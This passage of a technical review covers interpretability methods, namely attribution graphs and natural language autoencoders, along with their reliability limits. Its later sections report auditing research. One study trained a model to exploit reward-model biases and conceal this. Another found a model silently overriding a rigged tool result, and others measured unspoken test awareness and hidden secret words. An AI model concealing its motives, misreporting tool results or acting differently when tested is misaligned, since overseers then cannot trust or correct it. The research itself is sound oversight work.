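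In another test, which used descriptions of features instead of texts, the automatic groups scored 80.8 per cent and the human ones 66.6 per cent. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from such descriptions, while people also look at the prompt and the surrounding graph when forming theirs.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by their behaviour on four or five related prompts. One feature in the Dallas graph was active on the word "is", so it might have been a detector for that word. On the related prompts, it was most active on "is", "the" or "as" just before the word "capital", so they named it "say capital". They make these decisions by fixed rules, so other people can check them, but they chose the rules' thresholds by trial and error.

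Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features. The rules put 458 of them into eight groups, which gave a replacement score of 0.53. A person had put 21 features into five groups, which gave a score of 0.30, so more than two thirds of the influence from the prompt to the answer bypassed those 21 features.

### Testing the Dallas graph

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they saw any results, so they could not adjust the groups to fit those results. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group made the "Texas" features less active but hardly affected "say a capital". Inhibiting the "capital" group made "say a capital" less active, with little effect on "Texas". The swap that changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" used "California" features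 from a similar prompt about Oakland.

The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they look. With attention fixed, an intervention will almost certainly confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Only effects on the output or effects that pass through further steps could contradict the graph. The researchers also had to push features to negative values instead of zero to get clear results, and in the methods paper they usually picked the layers where the effect was largest.

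In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the resulting changes in later features. They also made the same changes to the substitute and to the model. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8). The differences grew quickly over further layers, so long chains in a graph deserve less trust than short ones.

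Birardi and Paulo show that the result of a swap test depends on which outcome counts as success. They repeated the state swap for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states in Gemma-2-2B, using their automatic groups and the default settings. The original answer disappeared in 92.8 per cent of cases, but it also disappeared in 83.4 per cent when they instead changed random features, matched in number and layer. The intended new capital appeared in 31.4 per cent of cases with the automatic groups and 4.6 per cent with the random features.

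Their headline success rate is 72.8 per cent. They counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of feature groups worked, and they searched over strengths when the default failed. Random features reached only 0.7 per cent with a similar search. That is lower than the random rate without a search, and a search should not lower a success rate, so they may have scored the two random conditions differently. Some of the combinations include the features that make the model say the new capital, and amplifying those could produce the answer without any reasoning about states. The Texas-to-California swap is a better test of the intermediate step because it leaves the answer features alone.

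Patel and colleagues tested the intermediate step on 100 questions about capitals. The step was a state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. Their software found a group for the state or country in 97 of them. GPT-5 mini's input included each question, which indicated what to look for. However, doubling the group's activation raised the probability of the correct answer, and setting the activation to zero lowered that probability, so the groups affected the output.

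### Prompts that the graphs do not explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from impression rather than measurement, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as successes, so the Dallas graph is not typical.

Holding attention fixed causes many of the failures. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which is active on 1945. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct or why it attended to that option. The researchers had to investigate further by hand to find features that seem to mark the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless.

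Error nodes can also make up most of the relevant part of a graph. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which can hide the reason for an output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, and it may answer a question because those features are inactive.

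### Weights that need no prompt

An edge depends on a prompt because it includes the source feature's activation and the attention patterns. One part of the connection does not. A feature's decoder vectors and a later feature's encoder vector are fixed after training, and their dot product is called a virtual weight:

V_st = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers before t) · (encoder vector of t)

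Interference makes these weights hard to use directly as a global explanation, even though they are the same for every text. Hidden states have only thousands of numbers but represent millions of features, so the features' directions overlap and almost every pair gets some weight. A feature for knitting may have a large weight to "say Austin" even if no text ever activates both.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 features of 18L on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. A larger sample might have shown some of these pairs active together, but their weights can't matter often.

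Their remedy multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA_st = V_st × E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t]

E is the average over a large set of tokens. The fraction is the average activation of s, with more weight on tokens where t is strongly active. Some invented values for "say Austin" show the effect:

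| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| knitting | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| proper name | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 |
| another state's capital | -2 | 0 | 0 |

The reweighting removes "knitting", as intended. But "proper name" now comes first despite its tiny weight, because it is active so often. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases. The reweighting also removes the strong and possibly important inhibition in the last row, because a feature that reliably keeps "say Austin" switched off is never active with it.

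For a feature that makes 18L name a game, the reweighted list contained far more sensible connections than the raw one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because features active on the same texts tend to have related labels. A useful control would be to multiply random weights by the same fraction, which might also produce a sensible-looking list.

TWERA also depends on the texts used to compute it. In a collection of film reviews, "say Austin" might be active mostly before the name "Austin Powers". The average activation of "Texas" would then fall, lowering its TWERA even though the model had not changed. *Circuit Insights* (2025) concludes that this dependence limits TWERA's reliability as a weight-based method.

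Reweighting also can't restore connections that the virtual weights leave out. Virtual weights cover only direct routes within one token position. In the Dallas prompt, the model answers at the word "is", and information about Dallas can reach that position only through attention. A map of virtual weights therefore lacks a link that the two-step explanation needs.

Restricting the analysis to addition worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense without reweighting. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for a number ending in 5. This comes close to a global explanation, but only for a task small enough to test completely.

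*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead tries to filter out interference by its effect on performance. In a toy model with 128 × 128 virtual weights, it ranks the weights, sets those below a cut-off to zero and measures the loss. With the best ranking, the reduced model had a lower loss than the full one, so some of the zeroed weights had been hurting performance. This experiment doesn't establish that the approach works for millions of features.

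### Does the same graph appear on other prompts?

The other way to get a global account is to compute many graphs and compare them. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) made this easier by providing an open library for computing graphs.

Single features are often too specific for an explanation of one prompt to apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had less general features. A hand-made group called "say during" could cover all twelve prompts, but it would contain different features for each prompt.

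Birardi and Paulo measured the overlap between graphs as the number of shared features divided by the number found in either graph. The average was 0.465 for questions about US states, 0.364 for products, 0.308 for books and 0.286 for paintings. Two graphs of the same size with an overlap of 0.465 share about 63 per cent of their features. Birardi and Paulo describe this as a test of different phrasings of the same question. But they report 1,225 comparisons for the 50 states, which is the number of pairs of states, so the comparisons seem to be between different questions.

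The Dallas and Oakland graphs overlap more than most. They share 148 features. Of these, 119 belong to the same group in both graphs and carry about half of each graph's influence. Another 15 belong to "say Austin" in one graph and "say Sacramento" in the other. These 15 presumably do something more general, such as promoting the name of a capital, and their label depended on the prompt. Reusing the label "say Austin" for them on a new prompt would therefore be wrong.

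*Circuit-Diff* (2026) merges graphs for several phrasings of one fact. It adds up each feature's scores over all token positions, since these differ between phrasings, and scales the totals to make the prompts comparable. It discards features whose effect changes sign from one phrasing to another. The remaining scores Φ(p) for m prompts are combined with a power mean:

merged score = ((1/m) × sum over p of Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

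Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary mean of 1. With ρ = 1/2, their combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the feature that recurs ranks first. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, so the feature with a single strong effect ranks first. The ranking depends on the choice of rule, as it does for word scores.

Most direct tests of paraphrases use a different kind of graph, whose parts are attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the connections between them, and the test results vary widely. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied GPT-2 small on a subject-verb agreement task, with 1,000 examples in different templates. The graphs overlapped substantially within a template but had almost nothing in common across templates. In *Query Circuits* (2025), the graphs for one randomly chosen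 question and its paraphrases shared 66 connections, out of 500 allowed in each graph.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much more stability when a model rates texts. In one case, the connections in the graphs overlapped by 74.9 per cent after the researchers reworded the instruction. Graphs computed from different halves of the same data overlap by only 65 to 70 per cent, so the new wording made no more difference than new examples did. When the researchers also renamed the labels in the prompt, the overlap in one case was between 39 and 56 per cent, depending on graph size.

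Whether the same parts recur across prompts also depends heavily on their size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how often inputs for the same task reuse the same parts, using a threshold of half the inputs. The median was 88.6 per cent for whole components and 3.9 per cent for neurons. Whole components are stable partly because each does many unrelated jobs, so finding the same one again is weak evidence of which concept the model used. Transcoder features are closer in size to neurons, so a mechanism that looks clear on one prompt may need different features on the next.

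## Describing hidden states in sentences: natural language autoencoders

The labels in an attribution graph are a few words long, and people have to work out how the labels fit together. A sentence can state a relation, for example that a user writes in English but seems to be a native speaker of Russian. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to take a hidden state as input and describe it in prose.

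### Training on questions with known answers

In LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt train a language model to answer questions about hidden states. In one training example, a user asks an assistant for a paradox about quantum mechanics. The model being trained receives a hidden state from that conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. The researchers know from the user's instruction that the right answer mentions logical paradoxes. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They found that an oracle answers better if it is first trained on a simpler task, such as reproducing the text around a hidden state.

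According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the main limit of this approach is that researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. They usually don't know the answers to the questions that matter most to them, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, so the oracle has to generalise from a narrow set.

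A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian may guess yes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. These oracles were trained on a single, narrow dataset, so better training might reduce both problems.

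### A description that has to rebuild the vector

A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, but with a piece of text in place of the list of active features. It needs no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic presented the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

The first part, the verbalizer, is a full copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The software replaces that token's embedding with a scaled copy of a hidden state h, and the verbalizer writes a description, z, in four or five short passages.

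The second part, the reconstructor, is a copy of the same model that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an added constant vector turns its last hidden state into AR(z), a reconstruction of h. Most of the Claude experiments used hidden states from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The verbalizer and reconstructor are first trained on summaries, because a plain copy of the language model has never received a hidden state in place of an embedding and writes nonsense when given one. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts that break off at random points and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the hidden state at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the summary. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about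 the hidden state.

The main training then minimizes the reconstruction error:

L = average over h and z of |h - AR(z)|^2

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative reconstruction error as its reward. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the ones that led to the best reconstructions more likely. Suppose the hidden state comes from a text on Korean history. If "a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty" leads to an error of 0.2 and "a recipe for soup" to 0.6, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the summaries.

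The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 - L / (average of |h - mean of h|^2)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If hidden states have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the error is 0.15, FVE is 1 - 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

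The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two parts could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while FVE rose. To look for a code in the finished autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

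The verbalizer could also quote the original text. It can't copy all of a long text in under 500 tokens, but a short quotation may be enough. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for the open model Qwen3-8B that was given only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A description could therefore get a respectable score by quoting those tokens, without telling a reader of the text anything new.

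### Do better reconstructions mean better descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on five tasks where they could predict what a hidden state should contain, such as facts about the user that the context implies. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores measure progress in training, not whether the descriptions give information that the text doesn't.

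The researchers also turned verbalizers into activation oracles by training them further on questions. These oracles did better than one trained directly from Opus 4.6. But extra reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and training on the preceding text took less compute and often worked as well.

### Editing a description to steer the model

A more direct test changes the description and checks whether the model's output changes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the hidden state:

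Δ = AR(edited) - AR(original)

h' = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Since the edited description contains the word "mouse", the difference might just make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one token and added the difference, odd answers were much more common than when they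 added a random vector.

They take this as evidence that the description captures a belief that influences the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which adding the vector works like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. The steering might then succeed even if the original description were wrong, because the edit itself supplies the information. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

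### Tracing behaviour to its source

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers examined five such transcripts, each with a different reply language. In all five, the descriptions named that language early and persistently, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

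This suggested that the model had learned to look for a user's "real" language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found some. This is some of the best evidence for the method, because the training data exist independently of the descriptions. We can't infer from it how often such leads are wrong.

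The auditing benchmark measures how often an auditing agent, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, uncovers a motive planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training texts included documents about a made-up Oxford paper that lists 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The agent succeeds if it discovers that the model knows it is exploiting such biases.

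*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fake documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

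The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained information about the fake paper. The phrase "reward model biases" in its output may have come from those weights, prompted by a hidden state that encoded only chocolate in a recipe. The discovery is useful to an auditor either way, but this possibility weakens the claim that the hidden state contained the motive. Running a verbalizer made from the unaltered model on the same hidden states would help distinguish the two explanations.

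### How often the descriptions invent details

Descriptions often contain things that are not in the text. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. Researchers who later retrained such an autoencoder give the results for Opus 4.6 as follows:

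| Kind of claim | Supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme, such as "Korean historical records" | 64% |
| Named person, place or work | 28% |
| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

Many of the false claims are close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, a description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. This was true only on average, so the error is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

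All these figures cover claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows the error rate for claims about what the model is doing. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can also draw conclusions that go beyond what the hidden state contains.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use descriptions to generate hypotheses and test them by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to calculate a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to that result. In an attribution graph, a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92", which supported this explanation.

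### From single tokens to claims about behaviour

Each description covers one hidden state at one token, so the researchers use two rules to aggregate descriptions. The first is to check whether claims are repeated across neighbouring tokens. They ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier descriptions.

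This helps filter out one-off inventions, but similar descriptions of neighbouring hidden states aren't independent evidence. The states come from nearly the same context, and the same verbalizer describes them all. A tendency it learned from the summaries could recur at every token.

The second rule counts transcripts, and the researchers used it to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises that it is taking a test without writing so. Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical. They therefore chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the 50 descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description indicated awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

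By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although it never wrote that it suspected this. The figure was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The model also counted as aware in two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, both about designing evaluations.

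The rule makes false alarms add up. If each description had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 22 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate on ordinary conversations makes this many false alarms unlikely for ordinary text, but it does not show the same for prompts that look like exam questions. The grader also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model might recognise the format of a benchmark without representing that anyone is testing it.

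Using only fifty tokens can also miss signs of awareness. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare conditions.

The results matched their predictions. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from that idea lowered the measure. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on each, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some state differs between tests and real use, and that this state could just as well represent how artificial the prompt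 is.

### Identifying a state without describing it truly

A low reconstruction error proves that a description contains enough information to find the hidden state, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it proves nothing else. They imagine a description with two parts. The first identifies the state by the words that activate it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second is the claim that the state's function is to soften bad news.

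The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case deleting the second doesn't change the score. If we replace the second part with a false claim, such as "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the score changes only to the extent that the new words move the reconstructed vector. A false claim that moves the vector closer to h therefore scores higher than a true one that moves it further away. Intervening on the model would distinguish the true claim from the false one, because suppressing a state that softens bad news should make the model blunter.

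When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one by one, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. This is some evidence that the score rewards truth, but all the deleted claims were about the text, so the test didn't cover claims about what a state does. Deleting false claims related to the subject also raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the subject and if truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest.

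*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well the score separates true from false claims, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model rewrote descriptions of hidden states from 40 conversations, changing one claim in each, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor turned the original and rewritten descriptions into vectors, and the version whose vector was closer to the actual hidden state scored higher.

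| Rival to the original description | Original wins |
|---|---|
| Description of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one claim changed | 60.2% |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48 to 51% |

The 95 per cent interval for the second row runs from 47.1 to 72.8, which includes the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The descriptions identified their hidden states perfectly, but the score hardly distinguished a description from a similar alternative.

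Geometry helps to explain this. The reconstruction is typically about 22 degrees away from the hidden state. Changing one word of the description moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so by Pythagoras the new error is about sqrt(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees, an increase of only 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrasing that keeps every claim the same raised the error by 1.78 degrees on average. Rewording a true claim can therefore raise the error more than changing a word to make it false.

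The figure of 60.2 per cent is weaker evidence against the reconstructor than it seems, because Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true. The checks on Opus 4.6 suggest that many of their details are not. Suppose only a quarter of the changed claims were originally true, and the original description won 90 per cent of the comparisons involving those claims and half of the rest. It would then win 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 of all comparisons, almost exactly the reported figure. The geometric result doesn't depend on the original descriptions being true, and it suggests that training does little to make individual words accurate, because changing one word has so little effect on the score.

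### Starting from false summaries

If truth hardly affects the score, an autoencoder that starts out writing falsehoods should be able to keep writing them. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. For a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one autoencoder on these false summaries and another on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the descriptions of 1,000 new texts. Here, a "plausible" claim means one that is true of the text.

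| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder's reconstructions eventually became almost as good as the first's, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible. The first autoencoder's statements became less accurate as its reconstructions improved, whereas the Claude autoencoders' rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

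Training removed statements that carried no information. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 of the 780 training steps. It took up space and was the same for every hidden state, so it didn't help to identify any of them. A false statement can remain if it varies with the text, because it still helps to identify the state.

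This is partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which is about those words, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

The percentages apply to one small model and a small set of training texts, and even the ordinary autoencoder was wrong most of the time. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, despite a lower FVE of about 0.61. But one case is enough to show that an autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states well from descriptions that are almost entirely false. The true parts of a description seem to come largely from the summaries.

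### Replies, and results on differences between models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain invented details, and don't claim that a good reconstruction proves a description true. They checked their case studies with steering, attribution graphs or training data. Šekrst and Geld grant this, but point out that such checks are hardest to find where an auditor most needs them. Nobody has a list of a production model's hidden goals to compare with the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld recommend separating a description's claims about what a state does from the part that identifies the state, and marking those claims as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test.

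Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give two reasons for preferring descriptions to asking a model whether it is being tested. First, a verbalizer sees one hidden state instead of the whole conversation, so it has less material for new inferences. Second, it is rewarded for encoding the hidden state completely, so its report may be honest even if the model's own answer would not be. Both reasons are speculative, and the second faces the same objection, since a complete encoding can identify a state without describing it truly.

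There is better evidence that the descriptions follow the hidden states closely. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave verbalizers vectors that they had never met in training. They used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" and computed

h(king) - h(man) + h(woman)

Across 30,176 analogies and four open models, the description included the missing word (here "queen") 80 to 87 per cent of the time when the hidden states came from the words themselves. It almost never included the subtracted word. When the description of the third word alone (here "woman") did not include the missing word, the description for the analogy still did 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

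A verbalizer that made up descriptions based on a few familiar cues would be unlikely to do this. Still, naming "queen" only identifies the vector, so the result is compatible with Šekrst and Geld's argument.

The same arithmetic can compare two models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted a model's hidden state from that of a fine-tuned version on the same prompt and had the verbalizer describe the difference. Some fine-tuned versions had learned to conceal a secret word, and the description revealed it for most of them. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so an auditor could find the word without the model generating anything. On versions that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, the method did better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best existing methods.

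### Tests on Qwen3-8B

Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original autoencoders, built tests that resemble an auditor's work but have known answers. In one, Qwen3-8B had to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the text, so the descriptions contained information that was missing from its answers about the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with access to such a model would gain little from the descriptions in this test.

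Another test is closer to the claims that worry Šekrst and Geld, because it concerns why the model gave an answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. When it answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to determine this from a description of the hidden state at the mark.

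Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised them. The researchers cite a similar result by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that using autoencoders was no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. One possible reason is that a hidden state contains little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

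Two other tests covered the period of a book and the method behind an answer to a maths problem. Scores on both fell after step 100, although the reconstruction kept improving. Longer training can therefore remove details that an auditor would want to keep.

Bazzani and Mossing propose four changes. Three of them are to give the verbalizer hidden states from 28 layers instead of one, to add a weighted average of the states at earlier tokens, and to end training with a short phase in which Claude rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. Combining these three changes improved the results on most tests and made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When the researchers rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

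The fourth change is to train the verbalizer on hidden states averaged over as many as 256 tokens, so that covering long transcripts takes less compute. Whether averaging helps depends on what an auditor is looking for. A secret word appeared mostly in descriptions of the token that opens the assistant's turn, so averaging diluted it. Signs that the model had invented a fact appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the window grew longer than the passage.

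The accuracy reward depends only on claims that Claude can check against the text or its likely continuations. The researchers instruct Claude to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so better accuracy on the text is not evidence that those claims have become more accurate.
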